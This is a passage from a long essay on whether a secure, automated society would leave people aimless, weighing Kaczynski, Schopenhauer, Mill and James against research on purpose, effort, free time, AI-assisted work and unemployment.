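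That reply overlooks Kaczynski's claim that harms imposed by other people leave a person humiliated and angry, which may be true. Many people would mind a flooded cellar more if a neighbour had caused it than if the rain had. But this would be only one factor in the comparison, and it doesn't show that a parent who lost three children to diphtheria was better off than one who worries about pesticides.

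Moen also points out that Kaczynski thinks humanity must return to pre-industrial life or face either extinction or a society like the drugged and docile one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Kaczynski gives no argument that these are the only possibilities, and elsewhere he insists that no society can predict its own behaviour for long.

Moen's most important complaint for a cybernetic society is that industrial society "simply cannot win" under Kaczynski's reasoning. Kaczynski says that if society gives people opportunities for the power process, those who need autonomy get nothing from them, because the system still has them "on a leash". He meant any opportunity that society provides, though Moen takes him to be talking about the freedom to go and live in the wild. Kaczynski's claim would rule out every remedy, including workshops, open land and vacancies for volunteers. The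 claim is too broad, because it would also apply to hunters, who depend on older people to teach them to hunt. Society can also provide opportunities without deciding what people do with them, as a public library does.

### Whether chosen goals satisfy less

Moen reports Kaczynski's view that only real struggle gives real fulfilment but doesn't test it, although it is the weakest step in the argument. Kaczynski's main evidence is that people absorbed in surrogate activities never rest. The rich man wants more money, the scientist moves from one solved problem to the next, and the long-distance runner keeps trying to go farther. But necessary goals recur too, since a hunter who eats a rabbit today has to catch another tomorrow. If people need a steady supply of goals, a satisfied person would also keep moving on to the next one. Restlessness would support Kaczynski only if people with necessary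 goals had less of it. He does say that many "primitive" peoples are content to sit for hours doing nothing, which is the right sort of comparison, but he offers no evidence for this claim.

Kaczynski concedes that many people say they get far more fulfilment from their surrogate activities than from staying alive. He explains this by saying that staying alive now takes trivial effort and leaves little autonomy. If he is right, their testimony shows only that people prefer a demanding pursuit they direct themselves to an easy job under supervision. We can't infer from it whether they would prefer hunting for food to studying marine biology if both were equally hard and equally free.

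He had observed only himself in both situations. In earlier notes about purpose, published by The Anarchist Library, he says that he found mathematical research exciting but increasingly asked himself what good a new theorem did him, until he became bored. Cutting firewood was monotonous, but it satisfied him because it was his only way of keeping warm. He still enjoyed hunting rabbits on the same steep slopes long after the excitement had gone. He adds that cutting wood would not have fulfilled him at all if he had been rich.

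His account deserves some weight because his experience contradicted what he had expected. As a teenager he had assumed that a hunter's life would need an artificial long-term project, such as building bridges over streams, but when he tried the life he didn't want one. In The Anarchist Library's text, however, he admits that many of his statements are unproved and that he means them to apply especially to men. He was also comparing work that had begun to bore him with a life he had daydreamed about since his teens, so someone who loved mathematics and hated the woods might have reported the opposite.

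Kaczynski's test for surrogate activities doesn't help, because its result depends on how broadly one describes the goal. Hirohito might not have missed studying the anatomy of sea creatures, but he might well have missed finding things out. Kaczynski describes science narrowly and love broadly. If he described love as narrowly, it would fail the test too, since a man who had happily married someone else wouldn't feel deprived of the wife he has now. Nobody would conclude that his marriage is a substitute for something more real. The test identifies goals that a person could have done without, but he may get just as much from them as from other goals.

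In UnHerd, the Cambridge scholar Sean Fleming traces Kaczynski's ideas to three academics: Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. Seligman is known for experiments in which animals that couldn't escape electric shocks later stopped trying to escape even when they could. Findings like that support the claim that hopeless struggles harm people, but they aren't evidence about people who succeed at goals they chose themselves.

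A proper test would compare people who had equally difficult goals, equal control over their work and equal rates of success, but who differed in whether they needed the result. It would be easier to test Kaczynski's claim that clear-sighted people recognize surrogate activities as such and so can't take them seriously. If he is right, people who often ask themselves why they are doing something should get less out of chess or pure research than people who rarely ask.

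### Schopenhauer's land of milk and honey

Long before Kaczynski imagined a man who could get anything by wishing, the German philosopher Schopenhauer, in *The Essays of Arthur Schopenhauer*, imagined a whole country of such people, a land of milk and honey where "every Jack obtained his Jill at once". He thought its people would die of boredom, hang themselves, or start wars and end up inflicting more suffering on themselves than nature inflicts on them now.

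Schopenhauer explained boredom by desire rather than effort. He held that pain is the positive part of experience and that satisfaction is only the end of a want or a pain. Drinking is pleasant to someone who is thirsty, but the pleasure ends with the thirst, and she then becomes bored unless she starts to want something else. He compared boredom to a bird of prey hovering over every life that is safe from need. In a passage of *The World as Will and Representation* (1819) quoted on the site Kwize, he likened life to a pendulum that swings between pain and boredom.

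Schopenhauer's conclusion follows if two psychological claims are true: that all satisfaction is relief from a want, and that a secure society removes wants faster than new ones appear. But he also writes that every satisfaction "lays the seeds of some new desire", which counts against the second claim. If desires renew themselves, people become bored only when they get what they want almost immediately.

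A rough calculation shows how quickly a society would have to satisfy people's wants to leave them with almost none. The average number of unmet wants a person has equals the rate at which she forms them multiplied by how long each one lasts. Someone who forms five new wants a week and waits two weeks for each will have about ten at any moment. If machines cut the wait to a day, she will have fewer than one, which is close to life in Schopenhauer's imagined country, where every want is met at once. But suppose that one want in a hundred is for something a machine can't hand over, such as playing the cello well or being on good terms with her sister again, and that each of these takes two years. Those alone will keep about five wants unmet. A cybernetic society could supply milk and honey at once, but it couldn't supply the love of a particular person, because that depends on how that person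 feels.

Schopenhauer thought that an unsatisfied want was itself a kind of suffering. But people in poor and dangerous societies have unsatisfied wants too, and theirs are usually more urgent. If he was right, we have a reason to be pessimistic about life in general, but it doesn't follow that security makes life worse.

The claim that all satisfaction is relief is hard to believe. Someone walking home may hear a neighbour practising the piano and enjoy it without having wanted any music. A follower of Schopenhauer could insist that she had wanted it without noticing, but then no observation could count against the claim. Psychologists who already ask people at random moments how they feel could also ask whether they had been wanting what they were enjoying.

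Schopenhauer also allowed an exception for purely intellectual interests, in which he thought people step back from life and watch it like an audience at a play. He lived on an inheritance and spent his days writing philosophy, so this exception covered much of his own life. He also argued that if life had value in itself, nobody would be bored, because existing would be enough. But something can be good without being enough to prevent boredom, just as a man can tire of lying on a beach even though the sun and the sea are still good.

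### Mill's question

In his *Autobiography*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill describes how the thought of getting everything he wanted took away his interest in pursuing it. From the age of fifteen he had wanted to be "a reformer of the world", and he congratulated himself on choosing a distant goal, because he could always make progress towards it and would never finish it. In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he hoped for in institutions and opinions happened at that instant. He knew at once that he wouldn't, and he felt that he had nothing left to live for. He kept working out of habit, but told himself that he couldn't bear to live like that for more than a year.

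Mill came to think that the flaw in his own life must be a flaw in life itself. He wondered whether, if reformers made everyone free and physically comfortable, the pleasures of life would stop being pleasures without struggle and privation to sustain them. He also worried that composers would run out of tunes, since an octave has only so many notes.

His unhappiness is poor evidence for that conclusion. Mill says that he was already in "a dull state of nerves", indifferent to things he usually enjoyed, so he might have answered no to almost any question about what would make him happy. He had also only imagined success, and the England of 1826 still had plenty to reform. If struggle keeps pleasures alive, he should have been enjoying himself, because nearly all of the struggle was still ahead of him. His account is also not very direct. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and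 the Paradox of Happiness*, calls the Autobiography a "notoriously guarded document". Mill drafted it in 1853–54 and then revised it, cutting some of the emotion from his description of his father, and it was published only after his death.

Mill's recovery is more informative, though it gives some support to each side. About six months into the crisis, he read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy whose father has just died resolves to be everything to his family. Mill wept, and from then on he felt less hopeless. The story was about being needed. In a cybernetic society the boy's mother would have had a guaranteed income, so she would have needed him less, though she would still have wanted him with her.

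Two years after the crisis began, Mill read Wordsworth's poems out of curiosity, without expecting them to help. He found in them a joy that had "no connexion with struggle", that everyone could share, and that would grow richer with every improvement in people's condition. This is also evidence against Schopenhauer, because such joy is a lasting pleasure and isn't just the end of a want. Adam Etinson drew the same lesson in *Is a Life Without Struggle Worth Living?* (The New York Times, 2017). Kanigan's *It's been a long day* quotes his hope and suspicion that everyone is capable of some such joy. Mill's friend Roebuck, a man of action, gives little support to that hope, since he preferred Byron and thought that Wordsworth wrote about flowers.

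The crisis also convinced Mill that people become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness. Kaczynski partly agrees, since both think that an activity won't fully satisfy someone who pursues it mainly for fulfilment. But Mill's suitable aims include an art or pursuit followed for its own sake. On Mill's view, Hirohito could have been trying to understand sea creatures and become fulfilled along the way. Kaczynski would have to show that Hirohito's real aim was fulfilment, and he can't show that just by pointing out that Hirohito didn't need to study sea creatures.

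### James at Chautauqua

Mill imagined a world in which reformers had succeeded, and the American philosopher and psychologist William James visited something like a small model of one. In *Talks To Teachers On Psychology*, James (1899) describes the Assembly Grounds on Chautauqua Lake, a summer town of many thousands of people that offered lectures, schools, every kind of sport and a chorus of seven hundred voices. It had no poverty, drunkenness or crime, and no police. He went for a day out of curiosity, was charmed, and stayed for a week.

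When James left Chautauqua, he was astonished to feel relieved. He longed for something savage to set the balance straight, even if it were as bad as a massacre. He decided that Chautauqua lacked danger and strain, and that human emotions seem to require "the sight of the struggle going on". He expected the whole world to become more like Chautauqua, and he feared that it was becoming irremediably flat.

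The argument's psychological premise is that people find life flat unless they can see others struggle. James's reaction is weak evidence for this. He had enjoyed the week while it lasted, and his relief at leaving may only show that he liked a change. He was also a visitor, and to find out whether such a place makes people aimless, one would have to ask people who had lived in one for ten years. If the sight of struggle is all that people need, novels might supply it, although James thought it sad to have to look for intensity in books.

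He soon changed his mind. From the train near Buffalo he saw a workman on the edge of a tall iron structure, and he realised he had been looking at life like "a remote spectator". He had been wishing for heroism without noticing the people who risked their lives every day on bridges, on freight trains and in mines. For a time he thought, as Tolstoy did, that the meaning of life lay in ordinary labour.

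But James then considered labourers. Walter Wyckoff, who had taken an unskilled job on a demolition site, wrote that he and the rest of the gang felt no pride in their work and only longed for the signal to stop. He summed up their lives as "hard, barren, hopeless". Their lives involved plenty of effort and unsatisfied desire, so by either explanation of boredom they should have been doing well. James concluded that hardship doesn't make a life significant unless the person endures it for an ideal, and that ideals are worth little in someone who makes no effort to carry them out.

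James was asking when a life deserves other people's admiration, which is closer to objective meaning than to felt purpose. He was also confident that people would always have the chance of such a life, because changes in wealth and social arrangements would make no "genuine vital difference" to it. That confidence is hard to reconcile with his suggestion, made against Tolstoy in the same lecture, that a given amount of courage may be worth more when it achieves something far-reaching. If so, a regulator that cancelled out what brave people achieved would make their lives less significant, even though they could still be brave.

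James ends with a passage by the Victorian lawyer Fitzjames Stephen, who imagined passengers crossing the Atlantic on a ship so large and steady that they don't feel they have left land. They have a pleasant voyage and brilliant conversation, but they never know the ocean the way people did who fought it for years in small boats. Stephen's passengers have lost this kind of knowledge even though they aren't bored and don't lack desires, and a survey of their mood or their satisfaction with the voyage wouldn't detect the loss.

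### Who praises hardship

People who praise hardship have often been spared it, as James noticed in his own case. He was a professor on a full salary when he wished for something savage. Even Wyckoff had joined the labourers by choice and could leave. James also quotes the preacher Phillips Brooks praising poverty, though Brooks admits that such words may sound "like mere mockery" to the poor. Kaczynski fits the pattern less well, because he did depend on the rabbits he caught and the wood he cut. But he too had chosen his way of life, unlike most farmers who go hungry when a crop fails.

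None of this proves the critics of security wrong. People who have always been secure know what security is like, so others should believe them when they say it bores them. But they are much less reliable about whether hardship would cure the boredom. The best judges would be people who have lived for a long time with both security and hardship, such as the old people in Harvey Lederman's Alpine valley, who miss their former way of life but wouldn't return to it.

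## What studies show about purpose, challenge and wellbeing

Kaczynski and James generalised about humanity largely from their own experience. Psychologists have since asked many thousands of people about purpose, effort and free time. Their studies bear on three claims behind the fear of aimlessness: that people do badly without purpose, that they need difficulty, and that they suffer when they have too much free time.

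### Purpose and survival

The best-known evidence that purpose is good for people comes from cohort studies, in which researchers ask a large group how much purpose they have and then track who falls ill or dies. *Sense of Purpose in Life and Subsequent Physical, Behavioral, and Psychosocial Health* uses the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Over four years, the quarter of its 12,998 participants with the most purpose were 46 per cent less likely to die than the quarter with the least. The two middle quarters had a 19 and 26 per cent lower risk than the quarter with the least.

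Alimujiang, Wiensch and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Life Purpose and Mortality Among US Adults*, also found a link between purpose and survival among 6,985 Americans over 50. But they used the same survey, so their result adds little independent confirmation. A review, *Psychological well-being as part of the public health debate?*, cites a pooled estimate from several studies, in which people with high purpose had a 17 per cent lower death rate than people with low purpose. The 46 per cent figure is much larger partly because it compares the two ends of the range.

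The main weakness of all these studies is that illness can destroy purpose. A man whose heart is failing may give up his allotment a year before he dies, and a survey taken that year would record him as lacking purpose shortly before his death. The study of 12,998 people partly deals with this by adjusting for the purpose people reported in an earlier survey, but that doesn't help if the illness began between the two surveys. In the same study, people with the most purpose had 23 per cent fewer strokes but got cancer, heart disease and diabetes about as often as everyone else. Perhaps purpose helps people survive these diseases rather than avoid them, or perhaps healthier people have more plans.

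The link seems to depend on having aims. The same review describes a five-year study of 1,361 older Americans that found no relationship between mortality and *meaning* in life, which people can feel without planning to do anything. Aimlessness is a lack of goals, so the results on purpose are the relevant ones. They give a cybernetic society some reason to care whether its people are aimless, even if those people say they feel fine.

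### Less purpose in richer countries

Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener compared 132 countries in 2014, using Gallup polls, and found that people in richer countries had less sense of meaning on average, as we would expect if security wears purpose away. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* reports their main result, a correlation of −0.33 between a country's average sense of meaning and its average life satisfaction, so either average accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation in the other. Among individuals, however, those who find their lives meaningful tend to be more satisfied with them.

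*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* calls Oishi and Diener's study the only one to compare meaning across a large number of countries. Researchers have since published the first results of a much more detailed survey in *The Global Flourishing Study* (2025), which covers 202,898 people in 22 countries. To measure purpose, the survey asks people to rate their agreement with "I understand my purpose in life" from 0 to 10 (*Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses*). Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which helps to run the study, reports that people in richer countries rate their lives more highly but have less meaning and purpose. Middle-income countries ranked highest overall, according to Harvard Gazette's *More proof that money isn’t everything* (2025).

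Two surveys that asked different questions both found that people in poorer countries report a greater sense of meaning, but struggle may have little to do with it. Oishi and Diener found that religion accounted for the link between wealth and meaning. People in poor countries are more religious, and religious people more often say that their lives have meaning. If that is the whole explanation, making life harder in Denmark would not give Danes more purpose unless it also made them more religious.

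A pessimist can reply that people stopped going to church because their lives became more secure. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* suggests that people turn to religion mainly to cope with misery, so a society that ended misery might also end much of religion. Security would then reduce purpose by weakening religion, though Kaczynski had a different mechanism in mind. Comparisons between countries can't settle this, because rich and poor countries differ in too many other ways.

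Believers also have an advantage on the question about understanding one's purpose. A woman whose church has taught her that she exists to serve God can give herself 10 out of 10, even if she has no goals for the coming month. Most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs, so their answers are weak evidence about life without work.

### Whether people want difficulty

*The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that people both avoid effort and value it. People and other animals generally choose the easier of two ways to get the same thing. But people also value things more when they have worked for them, and they sometimes choose an activity, such as running an ultramarathon, because it is hard.

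There is strong evidence that effort is unpleasant. Simply Psychology's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Association Between Mental Effort and Negative Affect* describes a pooled analysis of studies that used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how hard a task was and how it made them feel. Across many kinds of people and tasks, the more mental effort a task took, the worse people felt while doing it. They could still be glad of the effort afterwards, as most people seem to be after a marathon.

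An article in Neuroscience News suggests that people avoid wasted effort, not effort itself. It reports that people prefer the easiest path only when the rewards are strictly equal, and stop preferring it once the harder path offers enough reward. It also reports that children of about six smile more after achieving something difficult than after something easy. This suggests that people would still take up challenges such as mountaineering, but may be less willing to volunteer at the automatic kitchens, because a regulator makes the rewards of effort and idleness nearly equal.

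In 2008, Dan Ariely and colleagues tested the effect of wasted effort by paying male students to build Lego figures, at a rate that fell with each figure. Some students saw their finished figures pile up on the desk. For others, the experimenter took each figure apart while they built the next one. The pay was identical, but the first group built about eleven figures each before they stopped and the second group about seven. *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026) cites several similar experiments, in which people worked harder when they thought a task would be useful and less hard when they expected someone to ignore or discard the result.

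This experiment is the best experimental support for the claim that people lose interest in effort that makes no difference. But the students were doing a dull job for money, and the effect appeared only when an experimenter dismantled their work in front of them. Even then, they built seven Lego figures on average. Someone who loved Lego might have continued for much longer.

### Idleness, flow and working for food

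Experiments on idleness show that people dislike having nothing to do. Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2010) gave students about fifteen minutes to fill between two surveys. The students could hand in the first survey next door and wait, or walk to a more distant spot and back, and they got a sweet at either place. Only 32 per cent chose to walk when both places offered the same sweet, but 59 per cent did when the sweets were different but equally good. The students who walked reported feeling happier afterwards than those who waited, even when the experimenters gave them no choice.

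Timothy Wilson and colleagues (2014) left people alone in a bare room for fifteen minutes with only their thoughts and a button that gave them an electric shock. All of them had felt the shock beforehand and had said they would pay to avoid another, but 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button.

These results tell us less about a cybernetic society than people often assume. They cover a quarter of an hour in a place with nothing to do, whereas people with a guaranteed income would still have football, libraries and each other's company. Hsee's students only had to walk to collect a sweet, so they wanted to be busy but not necessarily to be challenged. The most useful finding may be that the offer of a different sweet was enough to make them walk. If people need so little reason to act, it might not be very hard to give them reasons to do things in a society without necessary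 work.

Easy entertainment may be a bigger risk than having nothing to do. Hidden Brain's *Doing It the Hard Way* lists recent tests of the effort paradox and related work on boredom, including a study by Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht (2024). They found that people who skip between videos to escape boredom end up more bored than people who stay with one. This fits Schopenhauer's land of milk and honey quite well, since viewers can satisfy any passing want with a tap.

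In 1989, Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre studied how often people experience "flow" in daily life. Flow is Csikszentmihalyi's name for absorption in a task that is demanding but within one's ability. They gave 78 American workers pagers for a week and asked them to report what they were doing and how it felt whenever the pager went off. They counted a moment as flow if the person rated both its challenge and their own skill above their personal average. By that definition, the workers were in flow for about half of their working time but less than a fifth of their leisure time. Yet they wished they were doing something else more often at work than at leisure.

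The most worrying interpretation is that people may be poor judges of what absorbs them and might choose less flow if they had more leisure. But the definition of flow used here requires only that people rate challenge and skill above average, not that they feel absorbed. Employers design jobs to use people's skills, so work can meet this definition without absorbing anyone. Workers may also choose undemanding leisure because they are tired. To find out whether people would keep choosing it for years, researchers would have to page people who didn't have jobs to recover from.

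Some animals work for food when they don't have to, which psychologists call contrafreeloading. Glen Jensen reported in 1963 that rats would press a bar for pellets even with a full dish of the same pellets beside them. Other researchers later saw similar behaviour in many species, though animals do less of it when they are hungry. One explanation is that the animal is learning about other food sources in case the dish runs out. Cats seem to be an exception. When Mikel Delgado and colleagues (2021) offered pet cats a choice between a food puzzle and a tray, most ate mainly from the tray.

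People who don't enjoy effort could perhaps learn to. Hause Lin and colleagues (2024) paid people for choosing harder tasks, then stopped paying them, and found only limited evidence that they kept choosing harder tasks. A school that hoped to prepare children for a life without necessary work would need a better method than temporary payments.

### Chosen difficulty and imposed hardship

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which explains why some difficulty helps people and some harms them. It holds that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to do well. Autonomy means acting for reasons one endorses, which people can do while taking advice or working in a team. Competence means being able to meet challenges and have an effect. Relatedness means being close to other people and mattering to them.

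The theory predicts that people benefit from difficulties they have chosen and can manage. A woman who takes up the cello because she loves the sound, practises pieces slightly beyond her and plays in a quartet has all three needs met. She wouldn't feel competent if her teacher started her on a concerto that was far too hard, and she would lose autonomy if the council made lessons a condition of her income, however well she played. Most hardship is imposed and often unmanageable, so the theory doesn't predict that people will benefit from it. The misery of Wyckoff's demolition gang is consistent with this.

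In both Kaczynski's power process and self-determination theory, people need to succeed at demanding things under their own direction. But self-determination theory also includes a need for connection with other people, which Kaczynski mostly leaves out, and it doesn't require a goal to be necessary for survival. Hirohito could have satisfied all three of the theory's needs by studying sea creatures with colleagues.

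The theory is less clear about redundancy. The cellist affects her own playing whatever machines can do, but it's hard to say whether a volunteer has any effect at the automatic kitchens, which cook less when she cooks more. Much of the evidence for the theory also comes from surveys in which the same people rate both how well their needs are met and their wellbeing, and a cheerful person may rate everything highly.

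### Too much free time

Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield (2021), in *Having Too Little or Too Much Time*, asked whether people can have more free time than is good for them. They first analysed a survey of 13,639 working Americans, half of whom had an hour or less of free time on a working day. People with more free time were more satisfied with their lives, up to about two hours a day, but extra time beyond that made no clear difference.

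Few of these workers had long stretches of free time, so the researchers turned to 21,736 people, with and without jobs, who had described the previous day hour by hour in the American Time Use Survey. They counted an activity as free time if at least 90 per cent of a separate group agreed that it was. The people who rated their lives highest had between two and five free hours that day. Ratings fell beyond five hours, even when the researchers left out the unemployed or everyone over 66.

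The fall was tiny. People rated their lives from 0 to 10, and beyond about three and a half hours, each additional free hour went with a rating 0.041 lower. Someone with eight and a half free hours would rate her life about 0.2 lower than someone with three and a half, whereas married people rated theirs nearly 0.6 higher than unmarried people. Free time accounted for only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in ratings. The survey also can't show that free time caused the fall, since depression can both leave a person with more free time and lower her opinion of her life.

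How people spent their free time mattered more than how much they had. When they spent it with others, their wellbeing ratings rose slightly with every extra hour. Ratings also didn't fall with more "productive" free time, meaning time spent on activities that a separate group had described as useful, fulfilling or worthwhile. These included hobbies, biking, bowling, golf and playing sport with children. Activities like bowling aren't necessary, so they are close to what Kaczynski called surrogate activities, but people who spent long hours on them showed no sign of being worse off.

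To look for causes, the researchers asked 2,565 people to imagine having a certain amount of free time every day for at least six months. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated their expected wellbeing at 5.52 with fifteen minutes a day, 6.00 with three and a half hours and 5.88 with seven hours. Fifteen minutes was clearly worse than three and a half hours, but the difference between three and a half hours and seven could have been due to chance. The people who imagined seven hours also expected to feel less productive, which accounted for most of their lower rating.

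In a last experiment with 4,046 people, the researchers also specified how people would use the time. When people imagined spending it unproductively, their expected wellbeing fell from 5.30 with three and a half hours a day to 4.90 with seven. When they imagined spending it productively, it rose from 6.08 to 6.20, which could again have been chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers told the first group that they would consider their time wasted and unfulfilling, which probably lowered their ratings. The experiment also doesn't show how many people would waste their time if nobody told them to, and participants were predicting how six months would feel rather than living through them.

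Sharif and colleagues see their results as support for self-determination theory. In their view, free choice provides autonomy, company provides relatedness and productive activities provide competence. If they are right, a cybernetic society would do more good by building sports halls and making sure people had someone to play with than by rationing leisure.

### Calhoun's mice

People who think that abundance is fatal often cite an experiment by John Calhoun, an American researcher on animal behaviour. In 1968 he put four pairs of mice in a pen with unlimited food and water, plenty of nesting material and no predators. The population grew to about 2,200, but mothers abandoned their young, some males fought constantly, and others withdrew and did little except eat, sleep and groom. After about 600 days no more young survived, and the colony died out.

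Calhoun's mouse colony is poor evidence about security, because the mice were well fed but also crowded and unable to leave. Calhoun blamed the number of mice. In the wild, young adults who find no place in a group go elsewhere, but in his pen they stayed and disrupted the others. He had no second colony with as much food and more room, so he couldn't separate the effects of abundance from those of crowding. Laboratories around the world routinely provide a rough version of that comparison when they give mice unlimited food and water, keep them in small groups, and breed them for many generations without a collapse.

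If his interpretation applies to people, some adults may give up when too many are competing for too few roles, and automation could reduce the number of roles. But unlike the mice, people can create new roles, for example by starting a choir or a football league when the existing ones are full.

### When a machine does part of the work

Researchers can't yet study people in a cybernetic society, but in 2025 and 2026 several teams studied how people's motivation changes when AI takes over part of a task. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to aimlessness. In it, 470 people reflected on the past year. Some then wrote three goals of their own, and the others received goals an AI had written from their reflections. The AI's goals were much more specific and measurable, but people felt less ownership of them. Two weeks later, 73 per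 cent of those who wrote their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47 per cent of those given the AI's.

So a regulator that detected people drifting and sent them excellent goals might achieve little. Self-determination theory predicts this, since the goals would come from outside. People with little confidence in their abilities felt the greatest loss of ownership, and a system designed to help would probably send them the most goals. Two weeks is short, though, and some people might eventually adopt a suggested goal as their own, as many do with a career a parent suggested.

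Doing the work matters as well as choosing it. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment in which about 270 professionals did writing tasks like those in their jobs. People who copied and pasted an AI's answers felt nearly 20 per cent less ownership of the result than people who wrote by hand, and found the work nearly 10 per cent less meaningful. People who used the AI to develop their own ideas reported almost no loss of ownership or meaning. The copiers' ratings of enjoyment and satisfaction were up to 29 per cent higher at first. But when everyone wrote the next task by hand, the copiers were 21 per cent less satisfied with their work than people who had written by hand from the start. Measuring only enjoyment of the first task would have made copying look beneficial.

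*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) found a similar pattern among 285 students who wrote short stories with AI. Students who only approved or rejected the AI's work were less satisfied, and wrote about their stories with less pride, than students who planned the story themselves or worked on it with the AI throughout. The evidence on satisfaction is uncertain, because some of the differences could have been due to chance once the researchers adjusted for how the students had felt about writing without AI. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a report on 408 people, found that AI use reduced people's sense of meaning and ownership, but less for those already satisfied with their jobs.

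Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 Americans and 250 Britons about real projects instead of assigned ones. Each person recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. Their intrinsic motivation, meaning how far they had done the work for its own sake, averaged 4.9 out of 7 for the Americans' solo work and 4.1 for their work with AI. The British averages were 4.8 and 4.2. But people choose when to use AI, and they may save it for projects they care less about. A man who writes his daughter's birthday poem himself and uses AI for a club newsletter would produce the same result even if AI had no effect on his motivation.

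Help from AI can also make people give up sooner. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, about half of them with AI help until the last three questions, which everyone answered alone. The people who had lost their help solved 76 per cent of those three, compared with 89 per cent for the others, and skipped more questions. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025), professional illustrators made a more deliberate choice. AI got them to a decent picture quickly, but further hours of work then improved it less than they would have without AI, so many of the illustrators sensibly stopped early and accepted a worse picture.

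Even the belief that a machine has done the work can affect how meaningful people find a task and whether they contribute to it. Nikolova and colleagues showed 3,628 Americans and Dutch people the same slogans for a campaign to encourage drinking water. They told some participants that a professional had written the slogans and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI found the task less meaningful, but only by 0.07 standard deviations, a very small effect. They were also less likely to offer a slogan of their own. According to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, 26 per cent of all participants offered one, and the AI label reduced the chance by about 13 per cent of that figure. Most of this drop came from the Dutch sample.

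The effects are harder to find outside experiments. Nikolova and colleagues cite population surveys in which people in occupations more exposed to AI are about as satisfied with their jobs and lives as everyone else. They also cite an experiment in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the gain was gone after two weeks. The losses in the other experiments might fade as quickly, since the Penn State experiment took less than half an hour. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* reviews studies in which AI-assisted teaching increased students' motivation, apparently by giving them more choices and immediate help when they were stuck. That fits the theory too, because the students were still doing the learning. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites evidence that employees find work with AI more meaningful when they take part in decisions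 and remain responsible for the outcome.

### Which premises the evidence supports

The premise with the best experimental support behind the fear of aimlessness is that people put less effort into work they think makes no difference. The Lego builders and the illustrators both did this, and the people who read the slogans did so to a small extent. There is also decent evidence that people dislike idleness, want to feel competent, and do better when they direct their own efforts. Purpose is plausibly good for people, but nobody knows how much of its link with long life is due to healthy people having more of it.

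The evidence doesn't support the stronger premise that people need hardship, or that only necessary goals can satisfy them. Sharif's cyclists and bowlers are evidence against it, but not conclusive evidence, because many of them also had jobs or families that depended on them. A bowling league might feel different to someone who had never been needed anywhere else. These studies also don't show how most people would spend their time if they never had to work, because in nearly all of them either a researcher set the task or the participants had jobs to go back to.

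## People who already live without having to work

Nobody has lived in a cybernetic society, but millions of people have spent years without a job, and researchers have followed many of them. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Stephanie Chan, Adam Bales, Katherine Hermann and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind compare several groups of people who don't work or don't need to. They start from the fact that unemployed people usually do badly and retired people usually do well, although neither group works. The reason for this difference should help predict which group people in a cybernetic society would resemble.

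### Bad lives made of good days

Economists count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and are looking for it. Unemployed people are less satisfied with their lives and have worse mental health than when they had jobs. Lost income explains only part of this, and the harm grows the longer they go without a job. Their day-to-day mood declines much less.

In 2008, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region for *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (2009). Each person divided the previous day into episodes and rated how strongly they had felt various emotions during each one. For one measure of mood, the researchers took each episode's average score for pleasant feelings and subtracted the average for unpleasant ones. They then averaged the results over the day,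 weighting each episode by its share of the person's waking time.

They found two opposing effects. Unemployed people felt worse than employed people doing the same kind of thing, which the researchers call the saddening effect. But unemployed people also spent the working day on things most people enjoy more than work, which the researchers call the time-composition effect.

Suppose an employed woman spends half her waking hours on weekdays at work, with a mood of 3, and half at leisure, with a mood of 5. An unemployed man whose mood is 4 all day has the same average as she does, although he feels worse than she does when both are at leisure. On Sunday, when she doesn't work, her average rises to 5 and his stays at 4. Knabe and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Employed people felt better on Sundays, but the gap almost disappeared on weekdays, and the two groups' average moods over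 the week didn't differ. Yet unemployed people rated their lives much lower than employed people did.

The sample may make the unemployed look happier than they are. Interviewers approached them at employment offices, and only about 15 per cent agreed to take part, so the most dejected may be missing. Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, used a representative British survey and found no clear saddening effect from unemployment, although a 2019 draft with the same title had reported that the unemployed enjoyed most activities less. Both versions put work among the least enjoyable parts of an employed person's day. In American data, *Job displacement and subjective well-being* found worse moods among women who had lost a job, whether through a layoff or a plant closing. On average, people without work do not seem to have worse moods than the employed, but some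 groups do.

After Ines, the lichen recorder, found out about the air sensors, she too had warm, pleasant mornings but a lower opinion of her life. A government that measured only mood could put half the country out of work and miss any resulting fall in how people judged their lives.

### Deaths after a plant closes

Job loss also kills some people. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, followed 33,070 Danish men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. Everyone loses their job when a workplace closes, so these men probably didn't lose theirs because they were ill. The researchers compared them with a much larger group of men in steady work, giving more weight to those who most resembled the displaced men, so that the two groups closely matched on age, education, pay, industry and earlier hospital stays.

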